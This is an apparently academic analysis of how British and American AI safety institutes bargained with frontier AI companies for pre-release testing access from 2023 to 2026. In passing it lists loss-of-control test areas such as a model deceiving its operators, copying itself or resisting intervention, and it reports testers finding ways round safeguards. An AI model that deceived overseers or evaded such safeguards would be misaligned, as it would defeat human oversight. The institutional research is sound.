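Either the three executives had signed before 24 May and somebody in Downing Street knew, in which case Sunak was responding to a warning from the companies, or TIME's informants, speaking long afterwards, confused two events, and he may have raised the subject himself. By June he was relying on such warnings in public. He told London Tech Week that "the very pioneers of AI" were worried about dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all", and announced that the three companies had promised "early or priority access" to their models.

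The extinction statement is only a partial problematisation in Callon's sense. Its signatories named a danger and said everyone should care about it, but they did not name an obstacle or present anyone as indispensable to overcoming it. The British government did both over the following months.

### The case for an outside tester

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on AI since 2018, became the Taskforce's chair in June. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, UK ministers made safety research a key focus for the months before an international summit on AI safety. Hogarth agreed to measures against conflicts of interest, including selling personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

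On 7 September the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce. The government said in a statement on the UK Parliament website that the new name acknowledged the Taskforce's role in evaluating risk at the frontier. In the Taskforce's first progress report (2023), Hogarth argued that a model that gets better at writing software could increase cyber threats, and one that gets better at modelling biology could increase biological threats. He wrote that managing those risks requires technical evaluations developed by a "neutral third party", because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

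Hogarth had now supplied the missing obstacle, the need for an examiner from outside the industry. Anyone worried about the danger faced it, including a company that wanted people to believe its assurances, and the Taskforce was offering to be such an examiner.

Civil servants were meanwhile preparing papers for the summit. Eight outside experts commented on the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), which officials labelled a discussion paper, not a statement of policy. Two of the eight, Bengio and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, also sat on the Taskforce's advisory board. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote another paper with help from more than 50 experts, after research that ran from April to September. It used "the government's chosen definition" of frontier AI, which covered only highly capable general-purpose models. The word "chosen"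 is apt, because the government could have drawn the line elsewhere. Its definition excludes a simple program that scores loan applications, even if that program treats many people unfairly.

Twenty-eight countries signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* at Bletchley Park on 1 November. The declaration recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and singled out misuse and "issues of control". It gave frontier developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. A smaller group took up testing the next day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the parties as ten countries, the European Union, and AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The list includes no unions or campaign groups, and it does not include China, which had signed the declaration.

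### "Minimise surprise"

The UK government published AISI's founding document at the time of the summit. It gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid or unexpected advances in AI.

Minimising surprise is an odd aim for a safety body, because surprise depends on what officials know. Minimising harm would require a view of which harms matter most and some power to prevent them. If AISI discovers in March that a model can help someone make a pathogen, and the company releases the model in April anyway, AISI has still fulfilled its mission.

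The choice had a political advantage. In her foreword, Donelan wrote that some risks were already harming people and that others were "more contentious and polarising". She wanted to move the debate from the speculative towards the empirical, and people who disagreed about extinction could agree to that. *AI Safety Institute: third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) quoted endorsements from Altman and Hassabis, who had signed the extinction statement, and from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who hoped that AISI would bring hard data to a field "rife with wild speculations". Gaining support from both sides was an achievement, though none of them had to give up anything to provide a friendly quotation.

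The government expected the first evaluations to cover four areas:

1. Dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that could help an attacker, for example in cybercrime, chemistry, biology, disinformation or acquiring weapons.
2. Societal impacts, including psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination and damage to democracy.
3. System safety and security, which covers how well safeguards stand up to people trying to break them.
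4. Loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

The second area includes much of what critics later accused the institutes of ignoring. Officials planned to do some of that testing after release, using incident reports and data on how people used the systems, and to build on work by the Ada Lovelace Institute and others. They also defined AI safety broadly, to include accidental and deliberate harms, whether physical, psychological, social or economic. The founders therefore included present harms in the definition, and the exclusion view is wrong about AISI if it means that they left them out. Later decisions about the remit determined how AISI treated those harms afterwards.

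In the document, companies would provide models, lend staff and act when governments identified risks. Other governments would receive results where it was safe to share them. Academics and civil society organisations would be partners and advisers. The public might get a way to report harms, and AISI might build platforms for gathering people's views on risk, but nothing gave the people affected by AI a right to decide what AISI tested.

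The government claimed that only governments can run evaluations related to national security, because these require "very sensitive knowledge". That claim covers much of the first area but hardly any of the second. Its other arguments for a state body were weaker. It said that evaluations should be publicly accountable and free of commercial pressure, that companies' own tests followed no common standard, and that outsiders could not verify them. Officials also thought AISI could be a trusted go-between, since competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what companies tell each other. These are good reasons to have an independent tester, but a well-funded non-profit could do most of what they call for. AISI's claim to be indispensable was therefore strongest on national security from the beginning.

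The government also conceded that AISI would have no regulatory role and that its evaluations would "depend on access to frontier AI systems", which the companies controlled. Callon's researchers could lower their own collectors into the bay, whereas AISI had to ask the companies for the systems it studied. On paper, then, companies had to go through AISI for independent evidence, which AISI could produce only with the companies' cooperation.

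### Where the people and ideas came from

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, Donelan's department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate in April to join. Hogarth credited him with influencing many of Britain's investments in frontier safety. Hogarth measured progress by the team's combined years of frontier experience, which rose from three in June to 50 by September and 150 by the end of October.

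Some early staff had worked at DeepMind and Microsoft, and others came from universities. The second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced that Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on the governance of very advanced AI, had joined. Geoffrey Irving, who had earlier worked at OpenAI and Google Brain, came from Google DeepMind in early 2024. The director, Ollie Ilott, was a civil servant from Sunak's private office who had previously run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. Three of the first seven advisory board members held national security posts, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

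Non-profits supplied people too, but their larger contribution was probably a way of testing AI systems. ARC Evals, a partner of the Taskforce by September, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to check unreleased systems for "autonomous replication and adaptation". Two months later, AISI's founding document listed the abilities to "autonomously replicate" and to "adapt to human attempts to intervene" as signs of possible loss of control. Officials probably took the idea from ARC Evals, though the similarity doesn't prove it. Apollo Research, another partner, studied whether models might deceive their developers. By September, the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement in May, was helping the Taskforce reach the wider scientific community.

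The Taskforce also worked with people outside this circle. The founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a public participation non-profit, joined on secondment to develop social evaluations. Heidy Khlaaf, who criticised AISI's change of name on behalf of AI Now in 2025, led a partner firm's cybersecurity work with the Taskforce. Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on social harms, joined in October as a research director. By February 2024 she had left that post, partly to concentrate on other projects, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, was leading the work on societal impacts.

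*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) offers an explanation of why companies, non-profits and officials found it so easy to talk to one another. It describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. The community's ideas come from effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (which gives great weight to the far future) and the study of threats to humanity's existence. The paper examines four places where the community shapes its members and develops its claims: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group, take a job building language models and use the forums to find ideas for making them safer. Members then move into companies, universities and policy organisations,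 and take the same assumptions with them.

Philanthropy paid for part of this growth. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, put large sums into the community in 2022, before FTX went bankrupt and the fund dissolved. The Taskforce's progress reports mention no philanthropic funder. At most, this evidence shows that donors helped create the pool from which the Taskforce recruited. Ahmed and colleagues studied the community, not the Taskforce, and their account doesn't show that any particular recruit shared the community's beliefs.

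Individual careers show how closely these organisations were connected. Christiano had run a team at OpenAI and co-founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, before he joined the Taskforce's advisory board.

### The civil society letter

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". Three British groups coordinated the letter: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over technology. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists signatories including Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and the main American and European union federations. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded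 'missed opportunity'* also names Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the government's AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, the former interim chair of an official data ethics advisory board that the government had disbanded in early September.

The signatories defined the problem differently. In the full text published by the TUC, they described the summit as a closed event, too concerned with remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Their examples were people losing jobs because of an algorithm, lenders profiling applicants by identity or postcode, biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and small businesses and artists squeezed out by large firms. Like the groups in AI Now's statement, they saw tackling such harms as preparation for dealing with later risks. They wanted a "powerful say and equal seat at the table" for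 the communities most exposed to harm, at the summit and in the work that followed.

The government and the signatories also disagreed about what the state was doing wrong. Hogarth complained that the state knew too little about AI. The signatories implied that police forces and other public bodies were among the users of harmful systems, and Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group said that British government institutions were exposing citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale". A state institute that tests companies' models does little to address complaints about the state's own use of AI.

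The government doesn't appear to have replied to the letter. The closest it came was a speech Sunak gave four days before the letter was published. Computer Weekly reported him saying that existential risk was not something people needed to lose sleep over "right now", but that the consequences would be very serious if it did materialise. He also asked how Parliament could write sensible laws for something nobody yet fully understood. Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit* cites an earlier explanation of the guest list by Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, who said the venue was small, so only 100 people could come. After the summit, the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* described the discussion as "broad and inclusive". Kak of AI Now had spoken there, which is consistent with the signatories'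 complaint that civil society's involvement was "selective and limited".

AISI's founding document included some of the signatories' concerns, listing bias, discrimination and privacy among the things to evaluate, but it did not give the signatories an equal role.

### Adopted or shaped together?

The argument that the government simply adopted the companies' definition rests mainly on the order of events. In April the Taskforce focused largely on growth. In May three company leaders visited Downing Street, and their warning about extinction appeared within a week of the visit. In June Sunak cited the warnings of AI's pioneers, and the Taskforce now focused on safety.

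Other facts fit this reading less well. GO-Science had begun its research in April, the month Rajkumar joined the department, so some officials were already working on frontier AI before the meeting. According to TIME, Sunak was the one who brought up the risks. The industry also had no single position, since Meta's leaders did not sign a statement that a non-profit had organised and many academics had signed. AISI's list of evaluations covered much more than extinction.

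Sunak became a paid adviser to Anthropic in 2025, which invites suspicion, although he is giving the money to charity. ACOBA, the official committee that vets such jobs, reviewed his dealings with the company. Its *Business Appointment Application* (2025) records one roundtable, the meeting of 24 May, and no one-to-one meetings. The committee found no suggestion that he had made decisions in office with the job in mind. This is evidence against private lobbying by Anthropic, but it depends on what Sunak and the Cabinet Office told the committee. It also reveals little about OpenAI, Google DeepMind or contacts between companies and officials.

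The evidence for joint shaping is better, but it only concerns how to test. TIME reports that the government negotiated the wording of the June promise with the companies and then asked for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The companies refused, and officials dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake. The two sides eventually agreed that companies would keep no logs of the government's tests, while testers would keep classified information out of the models and ask, for example, about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. Callon would recognise this as enrolment, because the bargaining changed what each side had to do. No published document shows companies and officials bargaining over which risks to test for.

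A better explanation than either is that the government and the companies drew on the same researchers. The Center for AI Safety collected the executives' signatures and then worked with the Taskforce. ARC Evals tested models for the companies before it helped the government. If so, nobody in industry needed to give ministers a definition, because the people advising both sides already had one. The government added the national security agencies, a wider list of harms and the claim that a public body should do the testing. This weakens the authority view on one point, because the leading companies had accepted that misuse and loss of control were grave dangers before AISI existed.

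The archives could show whether this is right. Downing Street's briefing papers for 24 May would show whether officials had written about loss of control before the executives arrived, and the Center for AI Safety's records of who signed when would resolve the puzzle in TIME's account. Drafts of AISI's founding document matter most. If companies commented on the four areas of evaluation and officials changed them in response, that would support joint shaping. If the list came almost unchanged from a company's paper, the government adopted it. If it came from ARC Evals or an academic adviser, that would support the common-source explanation. Earlier drafts might also contain proposed risks that were later removed.

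## Could companies refuse testing? Access from 2023 to April 2026

From 2023 to April 2026, no British or American law required a company to let a state institute test a model before release. The institutes had to bargain for access, and these bargains are the best evidence of what Callon calls interessement and enrolment. They show what the institutes could offer to keep companies in the role of test subject, and what the companies wanted before they accepted that role.

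### Promises without terms

When Sunak announced in June 2023 that three companies had promised "early or priority access", his staff did not know what the phrase covered. According to TIME, a small team in Downing Street was still asking whether the government would get the models' weights, run the models on its own secure hardware, or get only a link to a company's server, where the company could watch the tests. The companies refused to hand over the weights. They had spent millions of dollars protecting their models from theft, and a concession to one government would have invited requests from others, democratic or not. Officials decided that keeping the companies friendly was better than insisting on the weights. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, later said that AISI would ask again, "more intensely", if it came to need that access.

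The Bletchley summit brought in more companies. Ten, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, joined governments in recognising the importance of collaborating on tests of next-generation models, according to the UK government's statement on the session. Governments accepted an increasing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models, but only those developed in their own countries. Of the leading developers, only Google DeepMind had its headquarters in Britain. No company committed to handing over a particular model by a particular date.

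In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) nevertheless announced "a landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. Nobody published any promise that went beyond the statement. A company that later withheld a model would break the agreement as Sunak described it without breaking any published term.

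### From one early test to joint testing

In spring 2024 Politico reported that the promises had not been kept. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter summary of the report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared models with AISI before deployment, and only Google DeepMind had. This is compatible with AISI's own account from that May, which said it had tested one frontier model before release and spoke of "real engagement" from leading companies on further tests. The model was probably Google's Gemini Ultra. Three people told TIME that AISI had examined it before launch, and two of them said the test found no significant risks that were not already known.

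Anthropic was next to give AISI access, providing Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024. AISI shared its results with the American institute, as ITPro's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model* reports. A critical commentary, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, inferred that AISI had received "maximally shallow access", because Anthropic would have advertised anything deeper. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. The inference about Anthropic is weak because it rests on the company's silence, but the concern behind it is sound, since testers who cannot get past a model's refusals may miss abilities that users with more time will find.

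On 29 August 2024 the American institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under each memorandum, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release and suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that the memoranda were not legally binding. In a post on X quoted by SC Media, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark welcomed the agreements and called outside testing a "really important part of the AI ecosystem".

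The companies also had a self-interested reason to sign. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) placed the agreements amid a growing push for regulation, including California's SB 1047. A company that cooperates voluntarily can argue that no law is needed to compel it. The prospect of a law may therefore have been a strong device of interessement, although neither institute controlled it. California's governor vetoed the bill a month later and the cooperation continued, so the bill cannot be the whole explanation.

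The two institutes ran their first joint test that autumn, on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its biology, cyber skills, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* says they had access for a limited period. AISI found that users could routinely get around the version of the safeguards it tested. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release, and Anthropic still released the model on 22 October. The public learned of the safeguards finding four weeks later. The institutes pointed out that other companies' models had the same weakness, and their published account contains no request for a delay.

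OpenAI's o1 followed in December. Specialists from the National Security Agency and other federal bodies helped the American testers, which is some evidence that the institute could offer expertise a company would have trouble hiring. But the version of o1 the institutes received had faults in how it used software tools, so the testers had to build workarounds. They declined to draw conclusions about other versions in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. This time they tested three areas and did not test the safeguards.

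AISI tested 16 models in its first year, and TIME could establish that at least three of them reached the institute before launch. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reports that officials said in November 2024 that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because AISI was "world leading". This reputation had evidently not brought in every company, since AISI wanted to work with more. Legislation that the new Labour government had promised would have made this easier.

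### What each side gave and got

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both described what the two institutes had done for them. By then, testers had much more than chat access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave AISI to test its protections against biological misuse: prototypes of safeguards, versions of models with certain guardrails removed, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. The company also switched off some protections so that testers could examine others separately. From May until the release of GPT-5 in August, the two teams met about once a week.

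Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its classifiers, filters meant to detect attempts to get around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers could also see the classifiers' scores and documents on known weaknesses, and were in daily contact with the company's staff during critical phases.

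In return, the companies got findings they could act on. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports, which led to changes in its products, policy enforcement and classifier training. When government testers found a general method of evading Anthropic's safeguards, the company redesigned the underlying architecture instead of fixing the single flaw. Both companies singled out the governments' knowledge of national security, which supports AISI's claim to be indispensable in the area where that claim was strongest from the start. But the institutes were only one source of help among several. Anthropic also paid members of the public to report flaws, and OpenAI's other testing of its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours.

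The companies had an interest in appearing well examined, so their accounts should be read with some care. But OpenAI claimed less than CEPA, which said the company fixed every weakness before releasing GPT-5. OpenAI wrote that it had triaged the reports and that some of them led to fixes, but it did not date each fix. The American centre had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an assistant that operates a computer on the user's behalf, but it attacked the version that OpenAI had already released. It found two flaws that, combined with another technique, could have let a skilled attacker take control of a user's session. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI repaired the flaws within one business day.

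The institutes needed access to do their job. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the work is meant to improve governments' understanding of the risks and to help developers secure their systems. For AISI, access also meant some closeness to the companies. Irving told TIME that AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with them, and that this was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime". Araujo and colleagues report the criticism that this closeness might affect the institutes' impartiality. Outsiders can't easily check whether it does, because AISI often doesn't disclose its results or whether a company acted on them.

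In December 2025, Google DeepMind offered AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" as part of a wider agreement with the UK government. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) also covers a possible version of Gemini for government departments, another based on England's national curriculum, and scientific tools for British researchers. The parties wrote that the memorandum would give Google no advantage in procurement. But the wider agreement gave ministers more to lose if they complained about a missed test.

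In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) announced a research agreement between Google DeepMind and AISI, which also examines the company's products. The two would share models, data and ideas, and study how to monitor a model's reasoning, how models affect people's wellbeing, and how AI might affect the labour market.

| Arrangement | Access promised | Legal force | What the public terms leave open |
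|---|---|---|---|
| British announcement, June 2023 | "Early or priority access" | None | Which models, when, and in what form |
| Bletchley statement, November 2023 | Collaboration on testing before and after release | None | Any duty on a particular company |
| American memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Major new models, before and after release | Not binding | Length and depth of access; what happens if a company declines |
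| British memorandum with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" for 36 months | Not binding | What "priority" means, and whether it applies before release |

These gaps are normal for the industry. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that outside evaluators typically work under individual, confidential contracts, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of a test. They treated the two institutes' access as an example of deeper access. But evaluators of any kind rarely saw a model more than a few weeks before launch.

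### The Seoul commitments and the companies' thresholds

By 2024 the leading companies had also written rules for themselves, known as safety frameworks. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A framework names dangerous capabilities and sets a threshold for each. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards before the company goes further. In OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), for example, a model that scores "High" for capability requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk.

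At the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments turned this practice into a general promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed on 21 May 2024. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that each company would assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds for the most severe ones and explain how it would keep below them. A company that could not reduce the risks enough would not develop or deploy the model. The signatories listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* include Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the Middle East, Zhipu.ai from China and the large American developers. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

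The companies did not agree on a common definition of the thresholds, so each company still decided its own limits. Tech Monitor reported that they promised to take input from outsiders such as governments or independent watchdogs, but none of the Seoul commitments obliged a company to let a state institute measure how close a model was to a threshold. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds of their own, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives help with biological and chemical weapons as an example.

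The companies' thresholds and the institutes' tests nevertheless cover many of the same risks. The first joint tests covered biology, cyber skills, and software and AI development. OpenAI's first framework covered weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, persuasion and a model's ability to act autonomously. The tests come close to being boundary objects, in that a company can use an institute's result as evidence but still decides for itself whether its model has crossed the threshold. In its report on Claude Sonnet 5, for example, Anthropic (2026) itself determined that the model did not reach the threshold for automating AI research.

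The dates suggest that companies adopted thresholds before state institutes did. Anthropic published its framework about six weeks before AISI existed, and credited ARC Evals, the non-profit that later helped the Taskforce, with helping to develop the framework. On 5 October 2023 Anthropic replied to British officials who had asked about nine areas of safety. The first heading in *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* is "Responsible Capability Scaling", the government's name for rules of this kind, so officials were asking about thresholds within weeks of Anthropic's policy. They may have taken the idea from Anthropic, or both may have taken it from ARC Evals, but it did not originate with a state institute.

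The institutes later influenced the companies too. By late 2024 AISI was working with companies on specific thresholds, and Anthropic credited both institutes with testing its assumptions about how much evidence its threat models needed. Neither company published a threshold that it had changed as a result.

This matters for the first of the four tests, whether others accept the problem as stated. Anthropic and OpenAI already regarded weapons and autonomy as the dangers to measure, so their agreement with the institutes is poor evidence that anyone translated them. Samsung, Naver and Zhipu.ai are more likely to have been translated, because they signed at a summit that two governments had organised. But signing is easy, and those governments would deserve more of the credit than AISI.

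### Releases without a state test

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, and if Politico's report was right, AISI had not tested it. The company got some bad press. By the end of June, AISI had tested Anthropic's next major release, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before launch. By the end of August, the American institute had signed an agreement with the company.

A year later, in March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without details of its safety testing. On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published a letter accusing the company of setting "a dangerous precedent". The signatories included the digital rights campaigner Baroness Kidron and the former defence secretary Des Browne. TIME magazine confirmed that AISI had not received the model before its release. A spokesperson replied that Google had shared it with AISI, which must have happened afterwards. The government signed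 its memorandum with Google DeepMind less than four months after the letter, so the missed test had not prevented further cooperation.

Meta took part in the Bletchley statement and signed the Seoul commitments, but the Center for AI Safety named it among the companies that had not shared models before deployment. Officials' examples of companies that had come forward by November 2024 also did not include Meta, Mistral AI or xAI. This doesn't prove they refused, because companies and AISI keep many tests confidential. There is no public sign that any of the three lost customers or government contracts for lack of a state test.

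On this evidence, passage through the institutes was optional in 2023 and early 2024. From late 2024 it was expected of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it was never obligatory. Public statements by Anthropic and Google show that the expectation was real. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* cited the joint test as part of the company's effort to work with outside experts, and Google's spokesperson answered critics by pointing to AISI rather than denying any obligation to it. Two of the three companies also deepened their cooperation during a year of frequent launches, which is a fair result on the test of whether companies keep to their role under pressure. Google's record that year was mixed.

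A company that skipped testing lost the chance to hear about flaws while it could still fix them quietly. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* makes this point about a model that AISI did not receive in September 2026, after the American government had intervened. A company could use private testers or its own staff to find most flaws, but it had few alternatives to a state institute for questions that depend on classified knowledge of weapons. It could still launch its model without asking those questions.

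## The US government's own model reviews in 2026 and the dispute over British access

Until June 2026, an American company that launched a model without a government test risked little more than bad press. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of its two newest models, and the company switched them off. Neither CAISI nor AISI had the power to give such an order. Over the rest of the year, at least six American bodies had some say over who could see new models and when, and one of them asked companies to withhold their models from AISI.

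### CAISI's agreements in May

The change began in April with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts that Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected companies and organisations, which used it to look for security flaws. Officials in Washington then had to work out what the model could do and how to respond. Axios's *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the part of the White House that coordinates cyber policy, met technology companies and trade groups around the end of April. The office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of the models that federal, state and local governments use, though one of Axios's two sources said the plan predated Mythos.

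On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that its own centre, CAISI, had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI would test models before release and study them afterwards. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. CAISI could test in classified settings, and experts from other agencies could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. As in 2024, the announcement left open how long CAISI would have with a model and what would happen if a company declined.

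Lutnick had also made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI. Five large developers had agreed to testing before release, so the centre was stronger on paper than it had ever been.

The centre itself lacked stable leadership. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* says that one director, the former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, was reportedly pushed out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the head of NIST was still filling in in November. Reuters, again citing The Information, adds that in about April Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director. If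 that is right, the White House was already helping to run CAISI when the companies signed.

### The June order

Trump had planned to sign an order on AI security on 21 May but cancelled the event. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant who attributed the delay to pushback from industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI. On 2 June Trump signed, without a ceremony, a version that gave the government 30 days.

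The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. A developer could ask the government whether a model was a "covered frontier model", one whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold based on classified tests. It could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners" chosen by the two sides. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) wrongly describes this as 30 days before public release. Under the order, the government would get access before even the companies in a restricted programme like Anthropic's. The order states that nothing in its section on the framework authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

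CAISI does not appear in the order. NIST, its parent, appears once, among the bodies that the three lead agencies must consult.

| Body | Classified cyber tests | Deciding which models are "covered" | Access framework | Clearinghouse for software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Joint lead | Decides | Joint lead | Consulted |
| Treasury | Joint lead | No named role | Joint lead | Lead |
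| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Joint lead | Consulted | Joint lead | Consulted |
| National Cyber Director | Consulted | Consulted | Consulted | Consulted |
| President's science and technology adviser | Consulted | Consulted | Consulted | No named role |
| NIST | Consulted | No named role | Consulted | No named role |

In May, an official document made CAISI the companies' main contact for testing. Within a month, the June order let the director of the NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, decide which models were dangerous enough to be covered, with no duty to consult anyone at NIST. CAISI could still test models under its agreements, including for biological and chemical dangers, which the order left out. But it was no longer clear that CAISI spoke for the government on hacking, the danger that had prompted the order.

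People also disagreed from the start about what kind of order this was. The White House wrote on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Another firm's alert, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the order voluntary in form but pointed to the mechanisms it set up, including the NSA's classified benchmarks and a government-managed review window. The alert also described the order as the administration's first direct engagement with pre-release testing, which overlooks CAISI's 40 evaluations.

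Soon afterwards CAISI stopped publishing reports. Gizmodo cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the centre to pause them while agencies carried out the order. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked for publication to resume. In his letter, included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he praised CAISI's public findings on security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models and asked that the NSA and CAISI work together. He addressed it to Cairncross and Kratsios, not to Lutnick, which fits the report that they were helping to manage the centre. In November, ABC News reported that CAISI had still not resumed publishing.

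The pause matters because outsiders use an institute's publications to check that its claims about a model are accurate. Callon's researchers opened their collectors in front of colleagues, who could see the count. When a benchmark is classified, only officials and the developers and researchers they choose to tell can see the results.

### How voluntary the reviews were

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, ordering it to suspend exports of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 and to stop foreign nationals from using them. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) describes the letter, which Reuters had seen. The administration said it feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services might obtain the models and that people might use them for cyberattacks. Quartz reported that the administration was also worried about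 the models' guardrails, and that Anthropic withdrew both models from all users. Anthropic presumably did so because it could not easily tell which users were foreign. Lutnick later restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 approved organisations, but Fable 5 was still restricted in July.

Nobody called this voluntary. The June order's assurance about licensing applies only to the section that contains it and does not change the government's existing export powers. Anthropic's agreement to let CAISI test its models did not protect the company.

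On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported a softer intervention, in which the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios called it the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. On 24 June, Lutnick had talked to Sam Altman because he wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. Altman told his staff that a limited release was "not our preferred long term model" and that he hoped to release GPT-5.6 more widely a couple of weeks later.

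The reports differ on how willing OpenAI was. Axios's source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, and that the government was acting only because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Quartz reported that OpenAI accepted the list of partners only after officials pressed it to delay.

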